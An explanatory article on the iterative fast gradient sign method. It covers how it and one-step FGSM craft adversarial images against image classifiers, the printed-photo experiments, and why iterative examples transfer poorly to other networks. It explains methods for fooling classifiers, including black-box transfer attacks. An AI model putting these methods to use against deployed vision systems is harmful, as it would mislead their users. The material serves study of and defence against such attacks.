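# The iterative fast gradient sign method and why its adversarial examples transfer poorly

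## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and the one-step attack

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) is an algorithm for making adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio introduced I-FGSM in 2016 as an extension of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes a single step where I-FGSM takes many small ones. I-FGSM almost always fools the network for which the attacker computed the image, but other networks misclassify the same image much less often. In many tests, FGSM fools these other networks more often than I-FGSM does.

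### The loss as a function of the image

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and outputs a probability for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

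An attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images. Both use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a network, which yields the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel value as easily as with respect to a parameter. The list of pixel derivatives is the input gradient, g. If one of its entries is +0.3, raising that pixel value by a tiny amount raises the loss by about 0.3 times that amount. If the entry is negative, the attacker has to lower the pixel value to raise the loss.

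An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one, so a perturbation budget, ε, caps how much any pixel value may change. The change δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. The permitted images fill a box around the original. Work on transfer between models often sets ε to 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this value in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review that benchmarks attacks under common settings.

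The attacker then looks for the δ inside the box that maximizes J(x + δ, y). *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) states the problem this way. The attacker's actual goal is a wrong label, which a high loss only approximates. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, because the right class then has more than half the probability. With 1,000 classes, a loss above 6.9 guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the label depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes.

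### One step along the sign of the gradient

Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is computationally intractable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the original image:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the dot product g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The maximum norm makes this easy. It limits each entry of δ separately, so a large change to one pixel leaves just as much room for changing the next. The term gᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every pixel gives the fast gradient sign method:

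δ = ε·sign(g)

The dot product then equals ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For three pixels with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 2, the best change is (2, −2, 2), and the predicted rise in loss is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 1.42. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although it contributes almost nothing, because the norm limits each pixel's change separately. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of δ instead, the best change would be proportional to the gradient, as Chan (2020) explains in a university lecture on the method. After the step, the attacker clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.

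The same sum explains why faint changes do so much damage. If the entries of g have an average magnitude of m, the predicted rise is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels n even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its signs match the gradient's about half the time, so the contributions cancel on average.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step first on logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. On FGSM images made with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. With the same ε, a maxout network, which is a neural network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images of handwritten digits.

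### Where the linear approximation breaks down

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is certain to find the best δ if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. It is also enough that no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box, because the loss then keeps rising all the way to the corner that FGSM picks. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression even though the loss is curved, since the gradient changes in length while its entries keep their signs.

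Deep networks have no such guarantee. To check how far a given network departs from linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compute the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The average cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. They tracked it while training a network on FGSM examples, a common way to make networks more robust. Within one pass through the training data, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The network's accuracy on FGSM images jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under a many-step attack dropped from 40.1% to zero. The network was not robust, and it resisted FGSM only because its gradient at the original image no longer indicated where the loss was high.

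That is an extreme case, but one step can also fall well short on a normally trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked such a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of only 4 out of 255. The network still classified 38.0% of the images correctly after FGSM, but only 0.2% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack closely related to I-FGSM. The single step therefore missed an adversarial example within the budget for more than a third of the images. It missed them because of curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. When the researchers trained the network further on adversarial examples, the curvature fell sharply and the gap between the attacks nearly closed, with accuracy at 61.0% after FGSM and 56.9%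 after PGD.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the changes that one-step and multi-step attacks make to images from ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most work on transfer. For a standard Inception v3 network, the cosine between the two changes averaged 0.13. They are nearly perpendicular, so an iterative attack does much more than refine the one-step change.

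Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this premise directly and finds significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This counts against the explanation more than against the attack, because FGSM only needs the signs of the original gradient to be right on balance over the distance of the step to raise the loss, a much weaker condition than linearity.

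### Surrogate and target

So far we have assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and can therefore compute g. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients. Some black-box attackers query the model many times and use its answers. Others compute the adversarial example on their own network, called the surrogate model, and then try it on the target model without any earlier queries. Transferability is how often such examples fool the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used this method to fool the commercial image-recognition service Clarifai.com without knowing its model or training data.

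A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more per class, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) states that an example that fools the surrogate transfers if and only if the step from the original to the altered image also crosses a decision boundary of the target. This nearly restates the definition of transfer, but it describes transfer in terms of distances, which can be measured.

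*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances to and between the decision boundaries of networks that classify handwritten digits. In an adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was a Euclidean distance of 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attacker who overshoots the surrogate's boundary by about a fifth will therefore typically cross the target's as well. The changes in this experiment had a length of 5, much more than this requires.

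Digits are an easy case. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of five networks align well, even though the networks' gradients are almost perpendicular to each other. A point in the original FGSM paper partly explains how both can be true. Goodfellow and colleagues note there that, to fool a model, a change needs only a positive dot product with the model's gradient and a large enough ε. Two gradients can be almost perpendicular and still agree in sign slightly more often than not, and over 150,000 pixel values that small surplus adds up. But near-perpendicular gradients also mean that most of what a step does to raise the surrogate's loss does not help raise the target's.

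How often adversarial examples transfer depends on the pair of models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute transfer to overlapping features. In their account, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others, and models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. When they controlled the overlaps in small synthetic networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' feature arrangements became more alike. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that, among detectors of faked images, a shared architecture matters more for one kind of attack and shared pretraining and training data matter more for another. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that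 the surrogate and target are a poor match, not that the target is robust. Transfer can also fail between two models that are each easy to fool. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues built a variant of the digits task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

### Success rate and transfer rate

Papers measure transfer in two ways, and the choice can change which attack looks better. The success rate is the share of all adversarial images that a given model misclassifies. The transfer rate is the share that the target misclassifies, counting only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

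*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports both for the same experiments. In one experiment, the surrogate and the target were two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training examples, and ε was 16.

| Measure | FGSM | I-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on the surrogate | 65% | 78% |
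| Transfer rate to the target | 56% | 46% |
| Success rate on the target | 52% | 51% |

FGSM leads by ten points in transfer rate but by only one in success rate. The likely reason is that the transfer rate excludes images on which the attack failed to fool the surrogate. FGSM, the weaker attack, fooled the surrogate on fewer images, presumably the easier ones, which tend to fool the target as well. Leaving out the harder images therefore inflates its transfer rate.

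The success rate is also flawed when the test set includes images that the target misclassifies without any attack. The standard Inception v3 in Kurakin and colleagues' paper misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images, so a large part of both the 52% and the 51% is not due to the attacks. Liu and colleagues avoid this by testing only on images that all their models classify correctly.

### A better optimiser that transfers worse

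Even by success rate, the measure less favorable to FGSM, the one-step attack often beats I-FGSM on target models by more than a percentage point. Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested them on other networks, including VGG-16, which has a different architecture. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of the images and FGSM on only 49.2%. On VGG-16 the order reversed, with 36.5% for I-FGSM and 54.6% for FGSM. Dong and colleagues had found the same reversal nine years earlier with an Inception v3 surrogate. I-FGSM had a success rate of 100% on the surrogate and 22.8% on Inception v4, while FGSM had 72.3% and 28.2%.

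With the same surrogate, loss and budget, I-FGSM maximised the surrogate's loss better than the one-step attack but did worse on other models. This is surprising if the decision boundaries of different networks lie close together, because pushing an image further up the surrogate's loss should then help against the target too, or at least do no harm. The usual explanation is that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate, raising the loss through features that other networks do not share.

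## How the iterative attack works and what its first tests showed

FGSM uses a single gradient, taken at the original image, for the whole distance ε. I-FGSM covers that distance in small steps and computes a new gradient before each one, so the signs of each gradient only need to stay accurate for one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which was mainly about whether adversarial examples still work after someone prints them and photographs the printout.

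### The update rule

The image after t steps is xₜ. The attacker picks a step size α and a number of steps T, then proceeds as follows.

1. Start from the original image, so that x₀ = x.
2. Run the surrogate on xₜ and backpropagate to get gₜ, the input gradient of J(xₜ, y).
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of gₜ, which is +1, −1 or, rarely, 0.
4. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
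5. Clip every value that has left the permitted range. The result is xₜ₊₁. Go back to line 2 until T steps are complete.

In one formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ))

The clip enforces two limits. A pixel with value p in the original image must stay between p − ε and p + ε, and within the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a pixel that began at 100 must stay between 84 and 116, and one that began at 250 must stay between 234 and 255. The ε limit is measured from the original image, not from the previous step, so the small changes can never add up to more than ε.

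With T = 1 and α = ε, the procedure is FGSM. In general it needs T gradient computations, while FGSM needs one. The loop doesn't check for success, so if the surrogate misclassifies the image after the second step, the attack still uses the remaining steps to increase the surrogate's loss. The attack is also deterministic, so the same image, surrogate and settings always give the same adversarial example. In Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, the loop takes about twenty lines, several of which only do the clipping.

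### Two pixels by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, and let u and v be the changes that the attacker makes to them. Suppose also that the surrogate's loss is

J = u + 3v − v²

so that the original image, at (0, 0), has J = 0. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but adding a constant to J would not affect either attack.) The loss rises steadily with u. It rises with v only up to v = 1.5 and falls beyond that. The gradient is (1, 3 − 2v), and the budget is ε = 4.

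At the original image, the gradient is (1, 3). Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels by the full budget, to (4, 4). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 + 12 = 16 at that point. The actual loss is 4 + 12 − 16 = 0, no higher than at the start. Changing u adds 4 to the loss, but v has moved so far past the peak of its curve that it subtracts 4.

I-FGSM with α = 1 and T = 4 takes a different path.

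| Step | Image (u, v) | J | Gradient there | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 3) | u up, v up |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) | u up, v up |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | (1, −1) | u up, v down |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) | u up, v up |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 6 | | |

The second step carries v past 1.5, where the gradient for v is negative, so the next step moves v back. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. The attack ends at J = 6, close to the highest loss in the box, 6.25 at (4, 1.5). It does not reach that maximum because every step has length 1, however steep the gradient is, so v alternates between 1 and 2 from step 1 onward.

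I-FGSM can also leave part of the budget unused, as it does with v, which travels a distance of 4 over the four steps but finishes only 2 from where it began. In real images this happens to only some pixels, and Kurakin and colleagues note that their iterative attacks do not always end on the border of the permitted box. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the border, unless that would take the pixel outside the valid range of pixel values.

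### Step size and number of steps

In the original experiments α was 1, the smallest possible change to a whole-number pixel value. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule heuristically, to allow enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable.

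The rule allows more steps than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 16, a pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the edge after 16 of the 20 steps, and clipping keeps it there for the last four. A pixel that moves the wrong way for two steps can still reach the edge, since 18 − 2 = 16.

Most later work on transfer uses steps whose sizes add up to no more than ε. Dong and colleagues point out that the attacker can either clip to the box or set α = ε/T. With α = ε/T, the T steps move each pixel by at most ε, so clipping is needed only to keep pixels within the valid scale. The usual choice is T = 10, which makes α = 1.6 for ε = 16. Wang and colleagues use these values in their 2026 benchmark, and *Season* (2026), which proposes a way to refine the gradients in such attacks, also takes ten steps of ε/10. Under this convention, a pixel ends on the border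 of the box only if the sign of its gradient never changes. The two-pixel example follows the same convention, with α = 4/4. The 2016 rule would have added a fifth step, from (4, 2) to (5, 1), and clipping would have moved the result back to (4, 1), where J is again 6.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al.) defines I-FGSM with any step size of at least ε/T. Torchattacks defaults to ε = 8, α = 2 and ten steps, so the steps to a pixel can add up to 2.5ε. It also offers the 2016 step count as an option. Papers that report I-FGSM results at the same ε may therefore have run noticeably different attacks.

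### Choosing the wrong label

I-FGSM pushes the image away from its correct class and leaves open which class it ends up in. For handwritten digits that is good enough. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, though, and many of them are close neighbours, so the result may be an image that the network assigns to a slightly different breed of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, and for this they wrote a variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. It first asks which class has the lowest probability on the original image. Call this class z. The attack then lowers the loss for z:

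xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α·sign(∇J(xₜ, z)))

Here ∇J(xₜ, z) is the gradient, with respect to the input, of the loss computed with z as the correct label. The minus sign makes each step reduce this loss, which raises the probability the network assigns to z. The step size, number of steps and clipping stay the same. For a well-trained network, the least likely class usually has little in common with the true one, so a successful attack might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane. On the surrogate, this variant succeeded far more often than the untargeted attack, even though producing a specific wrong label is harder than producing any wrong label.

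### Projected gradient descent

Much of the literature on robustness uses the name projected gradient descent (PGD) for nearly the same attack. The name goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which described the multi-step version of FGSM as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative loss. "Projected" means that after each step the algorithm moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. When the set is a box, clipping each pixel value separately does this. The clip in the 2016 formula is therefore already a projection, although the benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) lists explicit projection as one of two features that PGD adds to the basic iterative method.

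PGD does differ from I-FGSM in starting at a random point in the box around the image rather than at the image itself. The software library CleverHans uses the same code for both, with the random start turned on for PGD and off for I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues kept the sign of the gradient in the update because it makes the step size easier to choose, although textbook gradient methods use the gradient itself. For small colour photographs, they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

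A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times on one image and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network for handwritten digits to resist attack, and it classified 93.2% of the images correctly after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after the best of 20 runs. A single random start makes very little difference. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) tested a seven-step attack and found accuracies of 43.2% with a random start and 43.27% without one.

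Mądry and colleagues also used restarts to examine the loss inside the box. For individual digits and small photographs, they started PGD from 100,000 random points per image and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses. If the same holds for the larger ImageNet networks, an attacker who looks only at the surrogate's loss has almost no basis for choosing between these maxima. That loss does not show whether they are equally effective against another network.

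There is some evidence that a random start hurts transfer, at least for one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before the one-step least-likely-class attack. The error rate rose from 69.6% to 80.0% on Inception v3, the network that supplied the gradient, but the same images lowered it slightly on Inception v4, from 39.2% to 37.2%. However, the random step used half the perturbation budget, leaving only half for the gradient step, which may be enough to explain the weaker transfer.

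### Success on the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues first tested the attacks white-box on a pretrained Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and perturbation budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget. Raising ε had little further effect until it passed 32, and by 128 accuracy was almost zero. At that size, FGSM adds so much noise that people cannot recognise the image either. I-FGSM made finer changes and reduced accuracy more than FGSM below about ε = 48, but it stopped improving as the budget grew. The team limited its later experiments to ε ≤ 16, where viewers see slight noise at most.

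Their second paper of the year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gives exact figures for another Inception v3 model, which classified 78.3% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Budget ε | Accuracy after I-FGSM | Accuracy after least-likely-class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63% to 69% for FGSM with budgets between 2 and 32, which is an accuracy of 31% to 37%. I-FGSM at ε = 16 left about a quarter of the images correctly classified, so it was only moderately better than FGSM on its own surrogate. The least-likely-class column shows that this variant found an adversarial example for nearly every image with the same ε, step size and number of steps. I-FGSM therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed within the budget.

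The top-5 error rate counts an image as misclassified only if the correct class is not among the network's five most probable classes. In the same paper's transfer experiments, I-FGSM with ε = 16 produced a top-1 error of 78% and a top-5 error of 76% on one Inception v3 surrogate. When the attack caused a top-1 error, it nearly always pushed the correct class out of the top five, and when the correct class remained in the top five, it was usually still ranked first. FGSM produced a top-1 error of 65% and a top-5 error of 46%.

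Later implementations do not have this weakness. Dong and colleagues report I-FGSM success rates of 98.6% to 100% on four surrogate networks, against 73% to 79% in the 2016 transfer experiments. The update rule is the same, so it does not readily explain the difference. The lower rates affect how to interpret the 2016 transfer results below, because the attack was still failing on a fair number of images even on the surrogate.

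### Printing and photographing the images

The photo experiment tested whether adversarial examples still work when the attacker can't control exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone. They held the phone roughly straight in ordinary indoor light, but deliberately did not otherwise control angle, distance or lighting. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program find, straighten and crop the individual pictures. The team then ran the cropped photos through the same Inception v3 model they had used to compute the attacks. They did not adapt any of the attacks to the printer or the camera.

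The team ran two tests, with 102 images each, for every combination of attack and budget. The first used randomly chosen images. The second, which the paper calls the prefiltered case, used only images that the network classified correctly when clean and mislabeled with a probability of at least 0.8 when adversarial, with the correct class outside the top five. This corresponds to an attacker who tries many images on a computer and prints only the most convincing ones.

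The main measure is the destruction rate. Among the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, this is the share that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The table below shows the results for ε = 16. Its two accuracy columns are for the random images.

| Attack | Accuracy on the digital files | Accuracy on the photos | Attacks undone, random images | Attacks undone, prefiltered images |
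| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

On the digital files, the least-likely-class attack is by far the strongest and FGSM the weakest, but the ranking reverses on photos of the printed images. FGSM was almost as effective on the photos as on the files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest this is because iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

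They had not expected the effect of prefiltering. Picking images on which the attack produced high confidence in the wrong label made FGSM more durable but both iterative attacks less durable. The rise in I-FGSM's destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0% could partly be chance, because each test used about 100 images and only about half of the random ones counted toward the rate. But at every budget they tried (ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16), prefiltering lowered the destruction rate for FGSM and raised it for both iterative attacks. The team concluded that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through subtle "co-adaptations", adjustments of the pixels to one another that do not survive the camera.

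A weakness of these tests is that each drew its own images, so they did not compare the attacks on the same pictures. A follow-up experiment without a printer fixed this by applying simple digital alterations to one set of 1,000 images, again with ε = 16. Changes in brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. FGSM was again the hardest of the three to undo, and the least-likely-class attack was the easiest.

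The network stayed the same throughout, so these experiments do not test transfer. Still, a network with a camera in front of it responds to an image a little differently from the network alone, and the attacker had no gradients for the combination. The paper also includes a small test on a different classifier, which ran in a demonstration phone app. When the team held printed images up to the app, its answer changed from the right label to a wrong one. They showed this live and on video but did not count how often it worked.

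### Transfer between four Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer systematically in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using four networks they trained on ImageNet. A and B are the two copies of Inception v3 whose FGSM and I-FGSM results appear in the previous section. C is an Inception v3 with a different activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied to the output of a network's layers, and D is an Inception v4. Each network served as the surrogate for the other three, which makes twelve pairs, and the tests used 1,000 random test images and ε = 16. All four networks belong to one family of architectures, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to very different networks.

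The least-likely-class attack did very badly from A to B, with a transfer rate of 13% and a success rate of 32%. On this pair, FGSM's transfer rate was ten points higher than I-FGSM's, but its success rate was only one point higher. A rough count over 100 images shows why the two gaps differ, assuming that the 22 or so images that A misclassifies without an attack remain misclassified after it.

| Out of 100 images | FGSM | I-FGSM | Least-likely-class |
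| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misclassifies after the attack | 65 | 78 | 100 |
| of these, A classified correctly before | 43 | 56 | 78 |
| of these, B misclassifies too | 24 | 26 | 10 |
| B misclassifies in total | 52 | 51 | 32 |

The transfer rate is the third row divided by the second. I-FGSM fooled both networks on 26 images and FGSM on 24, which is a tie, given the rounding and the sample size. I-FGSM has the lower transfer rate because it fooled A on more images, 56 compared with 43 for FGSM.

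The last row includes images that the networks get wrong even without an attack, as well as about six images for FGSM and three for I-FGSM on which the attack failed against A but happened to work against B. The least-likely-class attack has almost no images of the second kind, and only about ten percentage points of its 32% success rate are due to the attack.

The near-tie depends on counting top-1 errors. By the stricter top-5 criterion, B misclassified 28% of the FGSM images and 17% of the I-FGSM images. The transfer rates also differed, at 50% and 15%, so the choice of measure does not matter much here. B's top-5 error without any attack is about 6%, so FGSM added 22 points and I-FGSM 11. On A, I-FGSM had pushed the correct class out of the top five for 76% of the images. When the same images fooled B, the correct class usually stayed in the top five, so the errors on B were less severe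 as well as less frequent.

The two attacks also come closest on the pair A and B. In all twelve pairs, FGSM had a higher transfer rate, by 10 to 21 points, and a higher success rate, by 1 to 10 points (about 4.6 on average). With 1,000 images, each rate is uncertain by roughly three points either way, so the gap for any one pair may be due to chance. Twelve results in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they are not fully independent because the pairs share networks. FGSM's lead in success rate was widest when C was the surrogate, at 6 to 10 points.

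When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1% for each attack, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. An attacker who tests examples only on the surrogate would therefore see no reason to use the larger budget.

From these results the team concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice against a black-box model, and that the poor transfer of iterative attacks gave networks some indirect protection. The advice suited the three attacks they had compared, but later iterative attacks transfer much better than either FGSM or I-FGSM. The protection was also incomplete from the start. Kurakin and colleagues had trained an Inception v3 on one-step adversarial examples to make it robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network misclassified 26.6% of the one-step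 least-likely-class images computed on itself and 36.3% of those computed on an ordinary Inception v4, so the attack worked better without access to the network than with it.

Across their three attacks, Kurakin and colleagues saw a possible inverse relationship between how well an attack fools its surrogate and how well it transfers. They did not investigate it further, and the only possible explanation they offered was that iterative methods tend to overfit the parameters of a specific network.

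## The argument that the attack overfits its surrogate

In 2017, Dong and colleagues argued that the overfitting conjectured by Kurakin and colleagues comes from how I-FGSM searches for adversarial examples. FGSM relies on a linear approximation that can fail over the full distance ε, so its adversarial example "underfits" the surrogate and often doesn't fool it. I-FGSM greedily follows the current gradient at every step, so its example easily ends up in a poor local maximum and "overfits" the surrogate. Dong and colleagues put both words in quotation marks, and they propose adding momentum to I-FGSM to address the problem.

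Put together from two places in the paper, the argument runs as follows.

1. Networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, which is why adversarial examples transfer at all.
2. The boundaries are not identical. A network can have small regions where it alone misclassifies the image, and its loss has local maxima there.
3. I-FGSM only moves uphill from where it is, so it tends to climb the nearest maximum and stay there, whether or not other networks share it.
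4. Many of its adversarial examples therefore sit on maxima that only the surrogate has, and other networks classify them correctly.

The distance measurements described earlier are good evidence that models have similar decision boundaries. The claim that I-FGSM gets trapped is an inference. Observing this would require tracking the surrogate's loss and a target's loss along the attack's path, but Dong and colleagues report success rates and update directions instead.

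### Building an example as training a model

Near the end of their paper, Dong and colleagues compare finding an adversarial example to training a network. Most of the correspondence is straightforward.

| Training a network | Building an adversarial example |
| --- | --- |
| Adjust the parameters | Adjust the pixel values |
| Fit the training data | Fool the surrogate |
| Perform well on test data | Fool target models |
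| Collect more training data | Use more surrogates |

Earlier authors used the comparison with model training to explain results they already had, since momentum and additional data both help ordinary training. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from the comparison, treating the surrogate as training data and the target as test data. It also treats the surrogate's redundant parameters as noisy data, which the attacker should remove.

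By this analogy, an attacker with one surrogate is adjusting about 150,000 pixel values to fit a single data point, and so is very likely to overfit. More surrogates should therefore help a great deal, and they do. In Dong and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.1% of the images when it used three other networks together as surrogates, but on only 26.7% to 37.8% when it used one of those three alone.

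The theory of generalisation depends on training and test data coming from the same source, as they normally do. A surrogate, however, is not a random draw from a population that includes the target, which weakens the comparison. Some targets differ systematically from the surrogate, and poor transfer to them is more like testing a network on the wrong kind of data than like overfitting. In Dong and colleagues' results, for example, I-FGSM images computed on Inception v3 succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time on three networks trained to resist attack, but FGSM images did little better, at 5% to 11%.

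### A low peak or a peculiar one

In optimisation, a "poor local maximum" usually means a low peak, where the search stops although the loss is higher elsewhere in the box. An attack stuck on such a peak has fitted its surrogate badly, which in training would count as underfitting. In the overfitting argument, the phrase therefore has to mean a peak that other networks do not share, however high it is on the surrogate.

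I-FGSM's near-perfect success on Dong and colleagues' four surrogates shows that low peaks in the surrogate's loss can't fully explain its poor transfer. It doesn't rule them out, because the loss only has to be high enough to produce a wrong label, and a higher peak may exist nearby. But FGSM fooled the same four surrogates on 55% to 73% of the images and still transferred better in ten of the twelve pairs of ordinary networks. If a low loss on the surrogate caused poor transfer, FGSM should have transferred worse than I-FGSM.

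Poor local maxima may partly explain the weak transfer in Kurakin and colleagues' earlier experiments, where I-FGSM was weak even on the surrogate. Yet their least-likely-class attack was the strongest on the surrogate and transferred worst. The comparison is imperfect because that attack has a different objective, but it too suggests that failure to raise the surrogate's loss was not the main problem.

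The remaining explanation is that the attack climbs to a peak in the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate. White-box success cannot confirm this, because an attack can reach a 100% success rate on the surrogate whether or not other networks share the peak.

### Holes in the decision regions

The idea that networks have regions of their own comes from a set of figures by Liu and colleagues. They took one ImageNet photograph, of an anemone fish, and picked two perpendicular directions in image space, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. Each point in the resulting plane is the photograph plus some amount of each direction, and its colour shows the label a network assigns to that image. They drew this map for VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths.

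In all five maps, the correct label covers only a central patch. The patch is narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even for the networks that did not supply the gradient. Moving backwards along the gradient, which should make the correct label more probable, also leads out of the patch sooner than moving in the random direction, because the gradient changes along the way. The first wrong label along the gradient is "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the labels differ even among the ResNets.

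Another figure overlays the outlines of the five patches. They match well, except that VGG-16's patch has a small hole where the network gives a wrong label. An adversarial example in this hole would fool VGG-16 but none of the other four networks. Liu and colleagues suggested that such holes may partly explain why very small changes can fool one network without transferring. Dong and colleagues then identified the holes with the poor local maxima in which I-FGSM gets stuck.

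One hole in one plane for one photograph is limited evidence for this argument. The maps also show labels rather than the loss. Correctly classified images surround the hole on the plane, so an attack confined to the plane could get trapped in the hole. But I-FGSM can move in about 150,000 other directions, and some of them may lead out of the hole while increasing the loss. The hole may be a cross-section of a much larger region, possibly one that other networks share.

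Holes also appear in target models. Liu and colleagues moved another image along VGG-16's gradient and checked how ResNet-152 labeled it. ResNet-152 mislabeled the image over four separate stretches, with correct labels in between. Whether a perturbation transfers can therefore depend on its exact size, even when its direction stays the same.

Their attacks with Adam, an optimiser used to train networks, fit the idea that small changes move an image into a region that only the surrogate misclassifies. With a low learning rate, Adam changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of 1.2 to 1.6. Each surrogate misclassified all the images made with it, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. With a higher learning rate, the average change was about 23, and the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%.

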